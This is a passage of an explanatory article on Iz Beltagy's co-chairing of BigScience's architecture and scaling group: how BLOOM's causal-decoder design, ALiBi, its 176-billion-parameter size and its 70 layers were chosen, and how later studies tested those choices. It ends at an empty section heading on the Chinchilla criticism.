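# Iz Beltagy's work in BigScience: choosing BLOOM's architecture and size, and what OLMo took from it

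## BigScience and Beltagy's place in it, 2021–2022

BigScience was an open research collaboration that designed, trained and released BLOOM, a language model covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, coordinated the project, and French public bodies supplied the computer. Iz Beltagy, then a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, co-chaired the group responsible for BLOOM's architecture and size.

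The idea came out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI, which equips the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, which runs it. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write in *BigScience* that the three discussed what a cluster of nearly 2,700 GPUs (the processors used to train language models) could offer AI research, and soon settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. So the talks began with the machine, and the case for openness followed soon after. The application for computing time already named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

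That case rested on how closed the field was. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper and then sold access to it as an online service, but outsiders could not inspect the model or its training data. Beltagy's group ran into this problem in its work for *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted two smaller GPT-3 models as a baseline and had to guess their sizes from how closely their scores matched OpenAI's published ones. When the researchers' own model scored lower than the GPT-3 model they believed was the same size, they suspected the training data was the reason but could not check.

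Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) complain more broadly in *BLOOM* that only rich organisations could afford to train large language models, and that until shortly before BLOOM most kept them private. Partly as a result, most large models learned mainly from English. By their count, the research collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China before BigScience. There was also a political argument that design choices shape people's lives somewhat as regulations do, but companies make them without the same consultation. In BigScience's *How to join*, the organisers told applicants that the goal was research into large language models, not ready-to-use models for production.

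More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them, from 38 countries, contributed to something the project released. Participants worked in groups, ten at first and eventually thirty, on topics from data governance to carbon footprint, and many belonged to several groups. Each group had chairs, who met every two weeks. The organisers had planned for one year, but the workshop took about a year and a half. Groups decided by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. Akiki and colleagues write that because the Jean Zay supercomputer would be available only for a fixed period, groups that should have waited for one another's results worked in parallel.

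### What there was to design

BLOOM, like nearly all large language models, is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. The network's parameters are the numbers that govern these steps.

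Pretraining sets the parameters. The model works through an enormous body of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token which really did come next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers. For a text of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole is the product of its single predictions:

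p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and the vertical bar means "given". Training lowers the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of these predicted probabilities. A lower loss means that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

This only works if the model cannot see the token it is predicting, because otherwise it would simply copy it. An attention mask prevents that by fixing which tokens each token may attend to. GPT-style models use a causal mask, which lets information flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. But a designer can open the mask over the text the user supplies, such as a question, so that the tokens there attend to each other in both directions while the model still generates the answer from left to right. The network and its parameter count stay the same. Before committing to a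 design, BigScience needed to know, among other things, whether opening the mask helps.

The group could not settle such questions by loss alone. Losses are often not comparable between models that split text differently or have different training objectives, and a better loss does not always bring better performance on tasks. The group therefore relied mainly on zero-shot evaluation, in which a model must do a task described in words, with no worked examples. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluation software checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Le Scao and colleagues averaged accuracy over 27 tasks in EleutherAI's evaluation software, the EAI harness, where random guessing scores 33.3%. They preferred zero-shot evaluation to finetuning (further training on each task) because few users would finetune a model of BLOOM's size. They also checked whether giving no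 examples mattered much. It probably did not, because scores with no examples and scores with a few had a correlation of 0.93 across model sizes in GPT-3's published results.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that zero-shot scores can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. This makes it hard to tell a bad model from a bad prompt.

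BigScience could not train the full 176-billion-parameter model once with each design, which would have been the cleanest comparison, because it would have taken too much compute. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. BLOOM's final run covered 366 billion tokens and took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. The standard trial in the October 2022 paper, a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 112 billion tokens, took about 8.7 × 10²⁰. Training BLOOM once therefore took as much compute as about 440 trials. It also took three and a half months on the machine, and the project had no second slot.

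To choose BLOOM's architecture, BigScience stayed with families of models that were known to scale well and ran ablations, experiments that change one design choice and hold the rest fixed. Le Scao and colleagues mention two more extreme options in the BLOOM paper. The group could have copied an existing model and skipped the trials, or it could have turned to the many proposed improvements to the Transformer that hardly anyone had adopted, some of which might have helped a lot. The group could also fit a scaling law to runs at several sizes, giving it a formula that predicts the loss of a larger model from its size, data or compute.

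A trial model can also be too small. If two designs both score no better than guessing, comparing them doesn't show which is better, so the models had to be big enough to beat chance reliably. The group chose 1.3 billion parameters as a compromise between that requirement and the cost of training. For the April 2022 study, Wang and colleagues used larger models, with about 5 billion parameters or more.

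All of this assumes that what helps a small model will help a large one. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge the risk in the BLOOM paper, citing 2022 work by Tim Dettmers and others which found that in Transformers above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, a few internal values become far larger than the rest. Most of the design comparisons for BLOOM used models well below that size. The group could not repeat them at 176 billion parameters, so it remains uncertain whether the results hold at that scale.

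### Beltagy's roles

Before BigScience, Beltagy had co-written *Longformer* (2020), which adapted the Transformer to long documents. After BigScience he became research lead of OLMo, Ai2's fully open language model, and then co-founded Spiffy, now called Envive, which builds AI agents for online shops. Envive's staff biography, *Iz Beltagy* (copyright 2025), lists him as chief scientist. Meta had released XGLM, a smaller multilingual model, before BLOOM, so the biography overstates when it calls BLOOM "the first open multilingual LLM". Beltagy's group reproduced XGLM's results to check their own evaluation.

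BigScience's list of working groups gives Beltagy and Julien Launay, who worked at the French company LightOn, as the chairs of Architecture and Scaling. The group was a merger of two task forces, one set up to compare Transformer designs and the other to estimate the best combination of model size, data and compute before the expensive training run. About a hundred people signed up for the merged group. The list is undated, and chairs were changing when it was written, so it doesn't show how long Beltagy served.

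Chairs coordinated the work, organised the decision process, wrote summaries for the other groups and helped newcomers get started. They had to do the minimum work themselves only if nobody else was active. Beltagy's chairmanship is therefore good evidence that he helped steer the process, but only weak evidence of whose arguments prevailed. There is also some evidence against reading the design as his personal taste. The group's remit included attention over long texts, the subject of *Longformer*, but Le Scao and colleagues kept ordinary full attention in every layer because the less computationally demanding kind would save almost nothing at BLOOM's size.

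Beltagy is sixth of eight authors on the April 2022 study, and the byline gives him no special credit. Thomas Wang of Hugging Face and Adam Roberts of Google share first place as equal contributors, and a footnote names Launay and Colin Raffel, then at Hugging Face, as equal supervisors. The October 2022 paper has nineteen authors. Five of them, with Teven Le Scao listed first, are credited with equal contribution, and the last two, Launay and Beltagy, with "equal supervision". Launay, as co-chair and a supervisor of both studies, would have a better claim than Beltagy to be named as the group's leader.

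The BLOOM paper, by Le Scao and several hundred colleagues, lists Beltagy among 35 "Major Contributors", a category for people without whom BLOOM would not have happened or who gave BigScience more than 20% of their time. The names after the first are in random order. He is also one of 22 people listed under "Architecture and Objective". This second listing is limited evidence of his contribution, because the category includes every author on the group's two papers, whatever each of them did. It does show where his credited work lay, because he appears under no other subject heading. He had also signed up for the prompt-engineering group, but the paper does not credit him there.

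The papers and the working-group list show that Beltagy co-led the Architecture and Scaling Group and co-supervised the October study, but no single feature of BLOOM can be traced to him from these sources. Both studies carry the whole group's name and explain their choices in the first person plural, without attributing any to a particular person. Consensus decisions would have blurred individual credit anyway. The October paper thanks Ai2, Beltagy's employer, for running some of the GPT-3 evaluations, but Beltagy himself may not have been involved. Le Scao and colleagues made the notes of the group's weekly meetings public, and any account of who argued for what would have to start with those.

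The publication dates can mislead, because both papers came out after the decisions they explain. The configuration that BigScience (2022) posted while BLOOM was training already specified the number of layers, the method for marking the order of tokens and the other main choices. The April paper also cites the October one, so the second study was under way, and partly written up, long before its release. The order of events in 2022 was:

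- **11 March:** BigScience starts training BLOOM on Jean Zay and expects the run to take three to four months.
- **April:** Wang and colleagues publish their study of architectures and training objectives.
- **July:** BigScience releases BLOOM.
- **October:** Le Scao and colleagues publish their account of how the group chose BLOOM's design and size. The formal version follows in December, in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

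## Which architecture and training objective work best: the April 2022 study

GPT-3, like nearly all the largest language models of its time, was a causal decoder, a Transformer with a causal attention mask. A result from inside BigScience cast doubt on whether the project should build another one. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, an 11-billion-parameter BigScience model with an older design, the encoder-decoder. T0 equalled or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times as large, on nine of the 11 test datasets, all from kinds of task that T0 had not been trained on.

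After pretraining, the team trained T0 further on dozens of datasets that volunteers had rewritten as prompts. This multitask finetuning gave T0 a big advantage over GPT-3, which had no such training, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison because it was a causal decoder with much the same finetuning. T0 did better than FLAN on two datasets, about as well on two and worse on two, with less than a tenth as many parameters.

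More surprisingly, when Google's researchers finetuned a smaller causal decoder with 8 billion parameters, it got worse at unfamiliar tasks, while T0 improved even at 3 billion. Webson and colleagues left the question open but suggested two possible reasons: T0's underlying model had learned mainly by filling gaps in text, and T0's prompts were more varied.

The April 2022 study addressed this question by training every combination of architecture and objective under the same conditions. Its contribution statement credits Colin Raffel, who had also worked on T0, with proposing the project and the experiments. Beltagy's listed contributions are the co-chairmanship and help with editing the paper.

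### Three architectures, three objectives

In this example, each word counts as one token. A user supplies the first five words of "The capital of France is Paris", and the model has to write the sixth.

In a causal decoder, "capital" can attend to "The" and itself, but not to "France". A non-causal decoder does not apply the causal mask within the prompt, so "capital" and "France" can attend to each other.

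An encoder-decoder has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the five words of the prompt, and each word can attend to those before and after it. The decoder then generates "Paris", attending to its own output so far and, through extra "cross-attention" layers, to the encoder's results.

The training objective determines which tokens the model has to predict. In full language modeling, the usual next-token prediction, all six words of the example yield a training signal. In prefix language modeling, the software cuts the text at a random point, say after "of", and lets all the tokens before the cut attend to one another. The model then predicts only "France", "is" and "Paris". It cannot train on the prefix because tokens there can attend to the words they would have to predict. On average, half the tokens yield a training signal.

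Masked language modeling removes words from the middle of a text and trains the model to write them. The model might receive "The capital of", a marker and "is Paris", and have to write "France". Wang and colleagues used the version from T5, the Google encoder-decoder on which T0 was built. It removes 15% of the tokens, in runs of three on average, so a text of 100 tokens loses 15 and has about five gaps. A marker for each gap appears in both the input and the output, so the input has 90 tokens and the output has 20. Only the output tokens provide a training signal, and they make up about 18% of the total.

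The researchers gave each model the same number of tokens to process, because compute depends on how many tokens a model processes. With the same compute, full language modeling therefore gave a model more than five times as many predictions to learn from as masked language modeling did. The researchers treated this as a real advantage of the objective and didn't correct for it.

### The experiment

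The study compared six pairs of architecture and training objective. The causal decoder used full or masked language modeling, and the non-causal decoder and the encoder-decoder each used prefix or masked language modeling.

The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion. The comparison is still fair because each token in an encoder-decoder passes through only one of the two stacks. If each stack is as large as a whole decoder-only model, the compute per token is about the same. Cross-attention added roughly 10% to the encoder-decoders' compute, and they needed twice as much memory as the decoders.

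Each model trained on 168 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. The researchers then finetuned a copy of each on T0's training tasks for 13 billion tokens. They scored the models on the EAI harness, which has one prompt per task, and on T0's 11 test datasets, which have several prompts per task. For T0's tests, they took the median score across prompts. Including failed and preliminary runs, the study used about 830,000 TPUv4-hours (a TPUv4 is one of Google's AI chips).

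The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after multitask finetuning.

| Architecture | Objective | EAI before | EAI after | T0 tasks before | T0 tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Full | 44.2 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Causal decoder | Masked | – | 47.1 | – | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Prefix | 43.5 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | Masked | – | 51.0 | – | 55.2 |
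| Encoder-decoder | Prefix | 39.9 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | – | 51.3 | – | 60.6 |
| Random guessing | | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Before finetuning, the causal decoder scored highest on the EAI harness, with the non-causal decoder close behind and the encoder-decoder much lower. The T0 tasks barely distinguished the models at this stage because they all scored about as well as guessing. The table has gaps because models that have only learned to fill in missing words are poorly suited to ordinary prompts. Halfway through pretraining, these masked models scored between 34.6 and 37.8 on the EAI harness, and the researchers left them out of the later comparison.

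After finetuning, the encoder-decoder with masked language modeling now came first on both benchmarks, beating the ordinary causal decoder by 9.2 points on the T0 tasks but by only 0.9 on the EAI harness. When finetuned after only half the pretraining, it already scored 56.5 on the T0 tasks, more than any other pair of architecture and objective scored after all of it.

An encoder-decoder also came last after finetuning, so the results don't show that encoder-decoders are better at that stage. On the T0 tasks, replacing prefix with masked language modeling raised the encoder-decoder's score by 14.8 points and the non-causal decoder's by 1.2. The causal decoder's score fell by 1.1 points when masked language modeling replaced full language modeling. Masked language modeling therefore did help T0, as T0's makers suspected, but apparently only with an architecture that could use it.

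The study's causal decoder was even smaller than Google's 8-billion-parameter model, yet multitask finetuning on T0's prompts raised its score on the T0 tasks from 42.4 to 51.4. Google's model therefore more likely got worse because of its prompts, or some other difference in data or training, than because of its architecture.

### Converting one kind of model into another

The results left BigScience with a choice between two architectures. A causal decoder was best for free-form writing, while an encoder-decoder was best at following instructions after finetuning. Training both at full size would have doubled the cost.

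Causal and non-causal decoders have the same parameters, so switching the attention mask converts a trained model from one to the other. Wang and colleagues switched the mask and the training objective together and then continued pretraining, a process they call adaptation. They did this in both directions, from causal to non-causal and from non-causal to causal.

A non-causal decoder trained with masked language modeling was converted to a causal decoder with full language modeling. It needed 105 billion more tokens to reach the loss that a new model reached after 168 billion, so conversion was 1.6 times faster than training from scratch. The opposite conversion took 51 billion tokens and was 3.3 times faster than training a non-causal masked model from scratch. By training the causal model first, a developer could therefore produce both models with about 1.3 times the compute needed for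 one. Converting an encoder-decoder into a causal decoder gave worse results than training from scratch.

Based on these results, they recommend pretraining a causal decoder with full language modeling and keeping one copy for generating text. They recommend opening the attention mask on another copy, continuing its training with masked language modeling, and then applying multitask finetuning.

A lower loss does not always mean better answers, so the researchers also compared finetuned models. They gave one causal decoder 51 billion extra tokens of ordinary training and a second one 51 billion tokens of adaptation. After finetuning, the adapted model scored 54.9 on the T0 tasks, while the unadapted model scored 52.1, or 52.0 when finetuned with an open mask. On the EAI harness, Wang and colleagues write that the adapted model outperformed every other, but in their complete results it ties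 at 52.3 with the unadapted model finetuned with an open mask. Adaptation therefore gained about three points on only one benchmark, which weakens the case for the recipe. The adapted model also remained 5.7 points behind the masked encoder-decoder on the T0 tasks, even though the adapted model had been pretrained for longer.

### How much weight the results can bear

The study compared models at one size, on one English corpus, with one pretraining run for each pair of architecture and objective. It is unknown how much the scores would have changed in a repeated run, so differences of a point or less deserve little trust, including the causal decoder's 0.7-point lead over the non-causal decoder before finetuning. The encoder-decoder's deficit of more than four points is much more reliable. BLOOM was to be multilingual and about 37 times as large as the decoders in the study, which did not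 test the effect of either change.

The results also depend on the benchmark. OpenAI's researchers had hand-tuned the EAI harness's prompts for GPT-3, a causal decoder, whereas T0's volunteers wrote theirs to be natural and varied. To check whether this explained the difference between the two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues scored both sets of tasks with the GPT-3 prompts. The choice of tasks mattered more than the wording. Causal decoders did far better on the tasks that only the EAI harness includes, and much of that came from LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, almost exactly what full language modeling trains it to do.

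The average covers about 30 tasks, so LAMBADA alone could move a score by up to three points, more than the 0.9-point gap between the masked encoder-decoder and the causal decoder after finetuning. Three of the harness's datasets were also among T0's training tasks, so the finetuned models had already been trained on them.

None of this changes the main pattern, but the best choice depended on what a developer planned to do with the model, and BigScience wanted one that would be useful straight after pretraining. Le Scao and colleagues say they made BLOOM a causal decoder because causal decoders performed best at that stage and because the model could still be adapted later.

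### BLOOMZ skipped the middle step

BigScience later finetuned BLOOM, which gave it the chance to follow the whole recipe. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, BLOOMZ. The team extended T0's collection of prompted tasks to 46 languages and finetuned BLOOM on it. They stopped training the final 176-billion-parameter model early, after 2.09 billion tokens, when its validation scores were best.

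They describe no stage of masked language modeling between pretraining and finetuning. BigScience thus followed the first and last steps of its own recipe but skipped the middle one, adaptation. Sutawika and colleagues give no reason. The compute required may have been a factor, since adapting BLOOM on 51 billion tokens, the amount used in the April study, would have taken about a seventh as much as its entire training run.

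They did try opening the mask during finetuning, and list it among the ideas that didn't work. They say this result departs from earlier findings, including those of Wang and colleagues, but it agrees with the April study, where opening the mask without adaptation made no meaningful difference. The full recipe, which includes adaptation, remained untested on BLOOM.

The same team finetuned mT5, a multilingual version of T5, on the same tasks to produce mT0, an encoder-decoder with 13 billion parameters. As in the T0 puzzle, the smaller encoder-decoder beat a much larger model, BLOOMZ, on some tasks. With English prompts, mT0 scored 81.4% to BLOOMZ's 72.5% on a multilingual test of cause and effect, and 70.5% to 60.1% on working out what a pronoun refers to. The two were level on choosing the ending of a story, and BLOOMZ won on judging whether one sentence follows from another, by 53.0% to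 48.2%.

Sutawika and colleagues attribute mT0's overall lead to its architecture, masked pretraining, and longer pretraining (1 trillion tokens against BLOOM's 366 billion). The two models also had different pretraining data, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. The result still casts some doubt on BLOOM's design for tasks that are well defined and need short answers. The causal decoder looked better for longer writing. In the team's examples, mT0 was much worse at composing a fable, which they thought was probably due to its pretraining objective.

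### Later tests

Within months, Google researchers tried adaptation on a far larger model. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM, a causal decoder with 540 billion parameters. Using a method they called UL2R, they removed the causal mask from the first half of each training sequence and continued pretraining on a mixture of objectives: 50% prefix language modeling, 25% ordinary masked language modeling and 25% a harder version with longer or more numerous gaps. This took only 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16% more compute.

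The adapted model beat PaLM on 21 of 26 language tasks. A PaLM checkpoint adapted partway through training matched the finished PaLM's average score at about half the total compute. Le Scao and colleagues cite this work as confirming the April study's approach, which it partly does. The experiment shows that a very large causal decoder can benefit from a change of mask and objective, and with much less compute than the April figures suggested. But it did not test BigScience's recipe, because half the training mixture was prefix language modeling and the gains appeared without any multitask finetuning.

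In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared the two architectures more thoroughly. They object that the April study tested only one model scale and gave the encoder-decoder twice as many parameters as the decoder. They trained both kinds of model at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and kept the parameter counts roughly equal, so the encoder-decoder needed only about half the compute per token. They pretrained the models on 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of mostly web text, which is nearly ten times as many tokens as in the April study. The encoder-decoders used prefix language modeling and the decoders used full language modeling. They then finetuned the models on an expanded version of FLAN with more than 1,800 tasks.

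Average scores for the 8-billion-parameter models were as follows. "Few-shot" means that the prompt included worked examples.

| Model | Pretrained, zero-shot | Pretrained, few-shot | Finetuned, zero-shot | Finetuned, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Causal decoder | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Decoder with mask opened for finetuning | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

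The first half of the April result held up well. Before finetuning, the causal decoder scored higher zero-shot at all five sizes, leading by 11 points at 8 billion parameters. It also made better use of training compute, except at the smallest budgets. Finetuning again generally removed its lead, but at 2 billion parameters it still beat the encoder-decoder by 53.8 to 50.2 in the zero-shot test.

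Zhang and colleagues' results differed from the April study's on two points. In the April study, an encoder-decoder with prefix language modeling was the weakest of the six pairs after finetuning. Here the same combination performed about as well as the causal decoder with half the compute per token, so a good encoder-decoder does not need masked pretraining. Opening the decoder's mask for finetuning, which had not helped in the April study or for BLOOMZ, now added almost five points in the zero-shot test and produced the best of the three models. Zhang and colleagues finetuned for up to 190,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in the April study. A model may need that much finetuning before it can use attention in a direction it never had in pretraining, though they did not test this explanation. They still favour the encoder-decoder for its efficiency, because it processes more examples per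 second in both training and use.

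## Spending one million GPU hours: the choices behind BLOOM

After BigScience settled on a causal decoder, it still had to choose the training text, several parts of each layer and the size of the model. The October 2022 paper covers these choices. Its title refers to the budget for BLOOM's final run, one million A100-hours (an A100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia A100 GPU).

For the ablations, Le Scao and colleagues started with a plain 1.3-billion-parameter model built like GPT-2 and used GPT-3's training settings. They usually trained each version on 112 billion tokens. All the alternatives they tried came from earlier work. The table gives average accuracy on the 27 tasks of the EAI harness.

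| Choice | Average score in percent | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile 42.79; C4 42.77; OSCAR 41.72 | 112 billion tokens of each |
| Position of tokens | None 41.23; learned 41.71; rotary 41.46; ALiBi 43.70 | OSCAR, 112 billion |
| Activation function | GELU 42.79; SwiGLU 42.95 | The Pile, 112 billion |
| Extra normalization after the embedding | Without 43.46; with 42.24 | The Pile, 300 billion |
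| Languages | English only 41.72; 13 languages 38.55 | OSCAR, 112 billion |

One row of the paper's closing summary lists OSCAR's score as 42.79, the same as The Pile's. This is a misprint, since the paper gives 41.72 everywhere else.

### What the trials found

C4 and OSCAR both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Pile, which EleutherAI assembled, adds academic writing, source code and other curated sources. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that such a mixture beats web pages alone, but The Pile's lead over C4 is only 0.02 points. There is stronger evidence that OSCAR was the weakest of the three. The group had also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on OSCAR as an engineering test. It scored 47.09, while an OpenAI model they believed to be half the size scored 49.28. BLOOM nevertheless took 38% of its training text from a newer version of OSCAR, partly because the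 project needed the volume.

The second row concerns how a model keeps track of word order. A model with learned embeddings has a list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token's own list. If the model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, it has no list for position 2,049. Rotary embeddings instead take the numbers that attention compares and rotate them by an angle that depends on position, so the result of the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens.

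ALiBi (short for "attention with linear biases") is simpler. In ordinary attention, the model computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" from the later token, q, with a "key" from the earlier one, k. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ − m · (i − j)

Here i and j are the positions of the two tokens, and m is a fixed slope. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own slope. With n heads, the slope of head h is 2^(−8h/n), so a model with eight heads has slopes from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the first head subtracts 5 from the score and the last subtracts about 0.04. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a penalty of 5 cuts a token's weight by a factor of about 150, while a penalty of 0.04 barely changes it. Some heads therefore give most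 weight to nearby words, while others can use the whole text.

ALiBi scored two points above learned embeddings. It also kept working on texts longer than those in training, while rotary embeddings failed on them, but this doesn't affect the scores in the table. More surprisingly, a model with no positional information came within half a point of learned embeddings. The causal mask makes this possible, because how many tokens a token can attend to depends on its position.

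The activation function is part of the small network that processes each token after attention. GELU transforms each number separately. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers and uses one to scale the other, which takes 50% more parameters at the same width. To keep the comparison fair, the group narrowed the SwiGLU network to a width of 5,456. SwiGLU scored slightly higher but ran more slowly, so the group kept GELU for BLOOM.

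Further tests showed that the width caused most of the slowdown. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and the width of 5,456 is 170.5 times 32, so part of the hardware does no useful work. The width also doesn't divide evenly among the GPU's processors. Le Scao and colleagues had rejected SwiGLU because of the slowdown, but they recommended it for future models.

The embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, and extra normalization rescales that list to a standard range right afterward. Adding it lowered the score by 1.2 points. The model with extra normalization did worse after 300 billion tokens than the plain model did after 112 billion.

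Training on 13 languages caused the largest drop, 3.2 points on the English tasks. Both models processed 112 billion tokens in total, so the multilingual one was trained on much less English. The experiment can't separate that effect from competition between languages for the model's capacity. On XNLI, which tests in several languages whether one sentence follows from another, the multilingual model averaged 44.47%. Meta's slightly larger XGLM model scored 44.45% after training on more than four times as much text.

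### How far to trust gaps this small

Le Scao and colleagues describe several of these differences as significant, but they report only one run for each setting and no error bars. Their scores on individual tasks give some idea of how noisy the results are. On SST, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the plain model trained on The Pile scored 72.1% after 250 billion tokens and 50.1%, no better than guessing, after 300 billion. A 22-point fall on one task lowers a 27-task average by 0.8 points. So the gaps between GELU and SwiGLU, The Pile and C4, and learned and rotary embeddings are too small to support any choice.

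ALiBi's advantage looks more real. It beat learned embeddings on 19 of the 26 tasks for which the paper gives individual scores. Its biggest gain was 9.6 points on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but that gain is suspect because the resulting score of 68.4% is exactly what a model gets by answering "yes" every time. Without that task, ALiBi's average lead shrinks from 2.0 points to about 1.7. The extra normalization had a smaller average effect, but it was just as consistent, lowering scores on 21 of the 26 tasks.

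Repeating the runs would not have fixed every weakness, because some problems appear only late in training. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with 8-bit numbers, in which SwiGLU gradually amplified extreme values until training broke down after about 220 billion tokens. BLOOM used 16-bit numbers, so it might have been safe, but a trial of 112 billion tokens could not have revealed a problem that appears so late.

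### From a budget to 176 billion parameters

BigScience had 416 GPUs on Jean Zay for 18 weeks and kept 32 of them as spares. That left:

384 GPUs × 18 weeks × 168 hours = 1,161,216 A100-hours

The group expected each GPU to sustain about 150 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second). Some of that work would go to recomputing intermediate results that the GPU had discarded to save memory, so they counted only 100 teraFLOPS as useful. At that rate, their compute budget came to 4,838 PF-days, where one PF-day is a thousand teraFLOPS sustained for a day. They lowered this to 4,500 to allow for breakdowns and inefficiency, which was still more than the roughly 3,650 PF-days used to train GPT-3.

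The next question was how to divide the compute between parameters and tokens. The group fitted a scaling law to English-only models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters:

loss = 3.01 × C^(−0.046)

C is the compute in PF-days, and doubling it lowers the loss by about 3%. By this fit, the best use of the budget was a model with 392 billion parameters trained on only 165 billion tokens. The group treated these numbers as an upper limit on model size and a lower limit on training tokens.

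They wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens instead, so that rarer languages would not get too little text. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, made up about 0.03% of the training mixture. In a run of 165 billion tokens, the whole family would have had around 50 million. With the number of tokens fixed, the usual estimate C = 6ND gives the size. The budget of 4,500 PF-days is 3.89 × 10²³ operations, so:

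N × D = 3.89 × 10²³ / 6 = 6.48 × 10²²

The compute budget was enough to train a model with 216 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, or one with 162 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The group aimed for 160 to 200 billion parameters. At BLOOM's final size of 176 billion, the budget covered 368 billion tokens, almost exactly the number the model processed.

Rare languages also gave some reason not to make the model too small. In multilingual trials, the loss of models with under a billion parameters rose towards the end of training for Malayalam, Odia and Telugu. Le Scao and colleagues doubt that the models had memorised the text, because it contained no repeats, and think the common languages crowded out the rare ones. Their largest trial model, with about 6 billion parameters, improved steadily in every language, so avoiding this problem didn't by itself require anything near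 176 billion.

### Why 70 layers

A Transformer has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters besides its embedding, where L is the number of layers and d is the width, or how many numbers represent each token. A designer can therefore reach the same size with many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. In earlier theoretical work, Yoav Levine and others put the ideal depth for a model of GPT-3's size at 80 layers; GPT-3 has 96. The BigScience group aimed for 70 to 80 layers and measured the speed of 20 configurations, most of them larger than BLOOM.

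The main choice was between 82 layers with a width of 13,312 and 70 layers with a width of 14,336. The shallower model ran at 150 teraFLOPS per GPU and the deeper one at 146. That 3% gain was enough to train on about 11 billion more tokens over the whole run. Fewer layers would also let the finished model respond sooner. A third candidate, with 82 layers and fewer but larger attention heads, was slightly faster at 152 teraFLOPS, but the group rejected it because no comparable model had heads that large.

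Eighty layers was probably not among the options because of how BigScience split the model across GPUs. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes a pipeline in which each group of GPUs held a few consecutive layers. BLOOM's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens made its embedding larger than a normal layer, so the engineers counted the embedding as an extra layer at each end. With those two extra layers, a 70-layer model had 72, or six for each of the 12 pipeline stages, and an 82-layer model had 84, or seven per stage, but no size in between divided evenly.

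### The normalization BLOOM kept

BLOOM's final design followed the trials in using ALiBi but went against them by normalizing right after the embedding. Before the A100s were available, the engineers had spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter test model on older GPUs, but its loss kept diverging, meaning that it shot up and never recovered. While experimenting with the bitsandbytes library, they found that this extra normalization made training much more stable, so they used it in BLOOM.

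They later blamed the number format. The rehearsal used float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is about 65,500, so even 256 × 256 is too large. BLOOM's final run used bfloat16, which also takes 16 bits but has the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers, with lower precision. In the BLOOM paper, Le Scao and colleagues concede that bfloat16 may have made the extra normalization unnecessary.

The team had little opportunity to find out. According to Hugging Face, it got access to the A100s only at the last moment and spent the two months before the launch debugging new code for bfloat16. Giving up about a point of accuracy to protect the only run they would get seems reasonable, though there is no evidence that BLOOM needed the protection. The training loss spiked only once and soon recovered, but because both safeguards were in place, nobody can tell from this which of them kept the run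 stable.

Hardware and software failures caused more trouble during training than the model itself. One or two GPUs failed each week, and each crash lost about an hour and a half of training because the engineers saved a copy of the model every three hours. Bugs and full disks stopped the run for five to ten hours several times. BLOOM still finished on schedule, after 1,082,990 A100-hours. Dividing its 3.87 × 10²³ operations by that time gives about 99 teraFLOPS per GPU, compared with the planned 100.

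BigScience estimated that the final run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and that intermediate training runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest.

### The Chinchilla criticism

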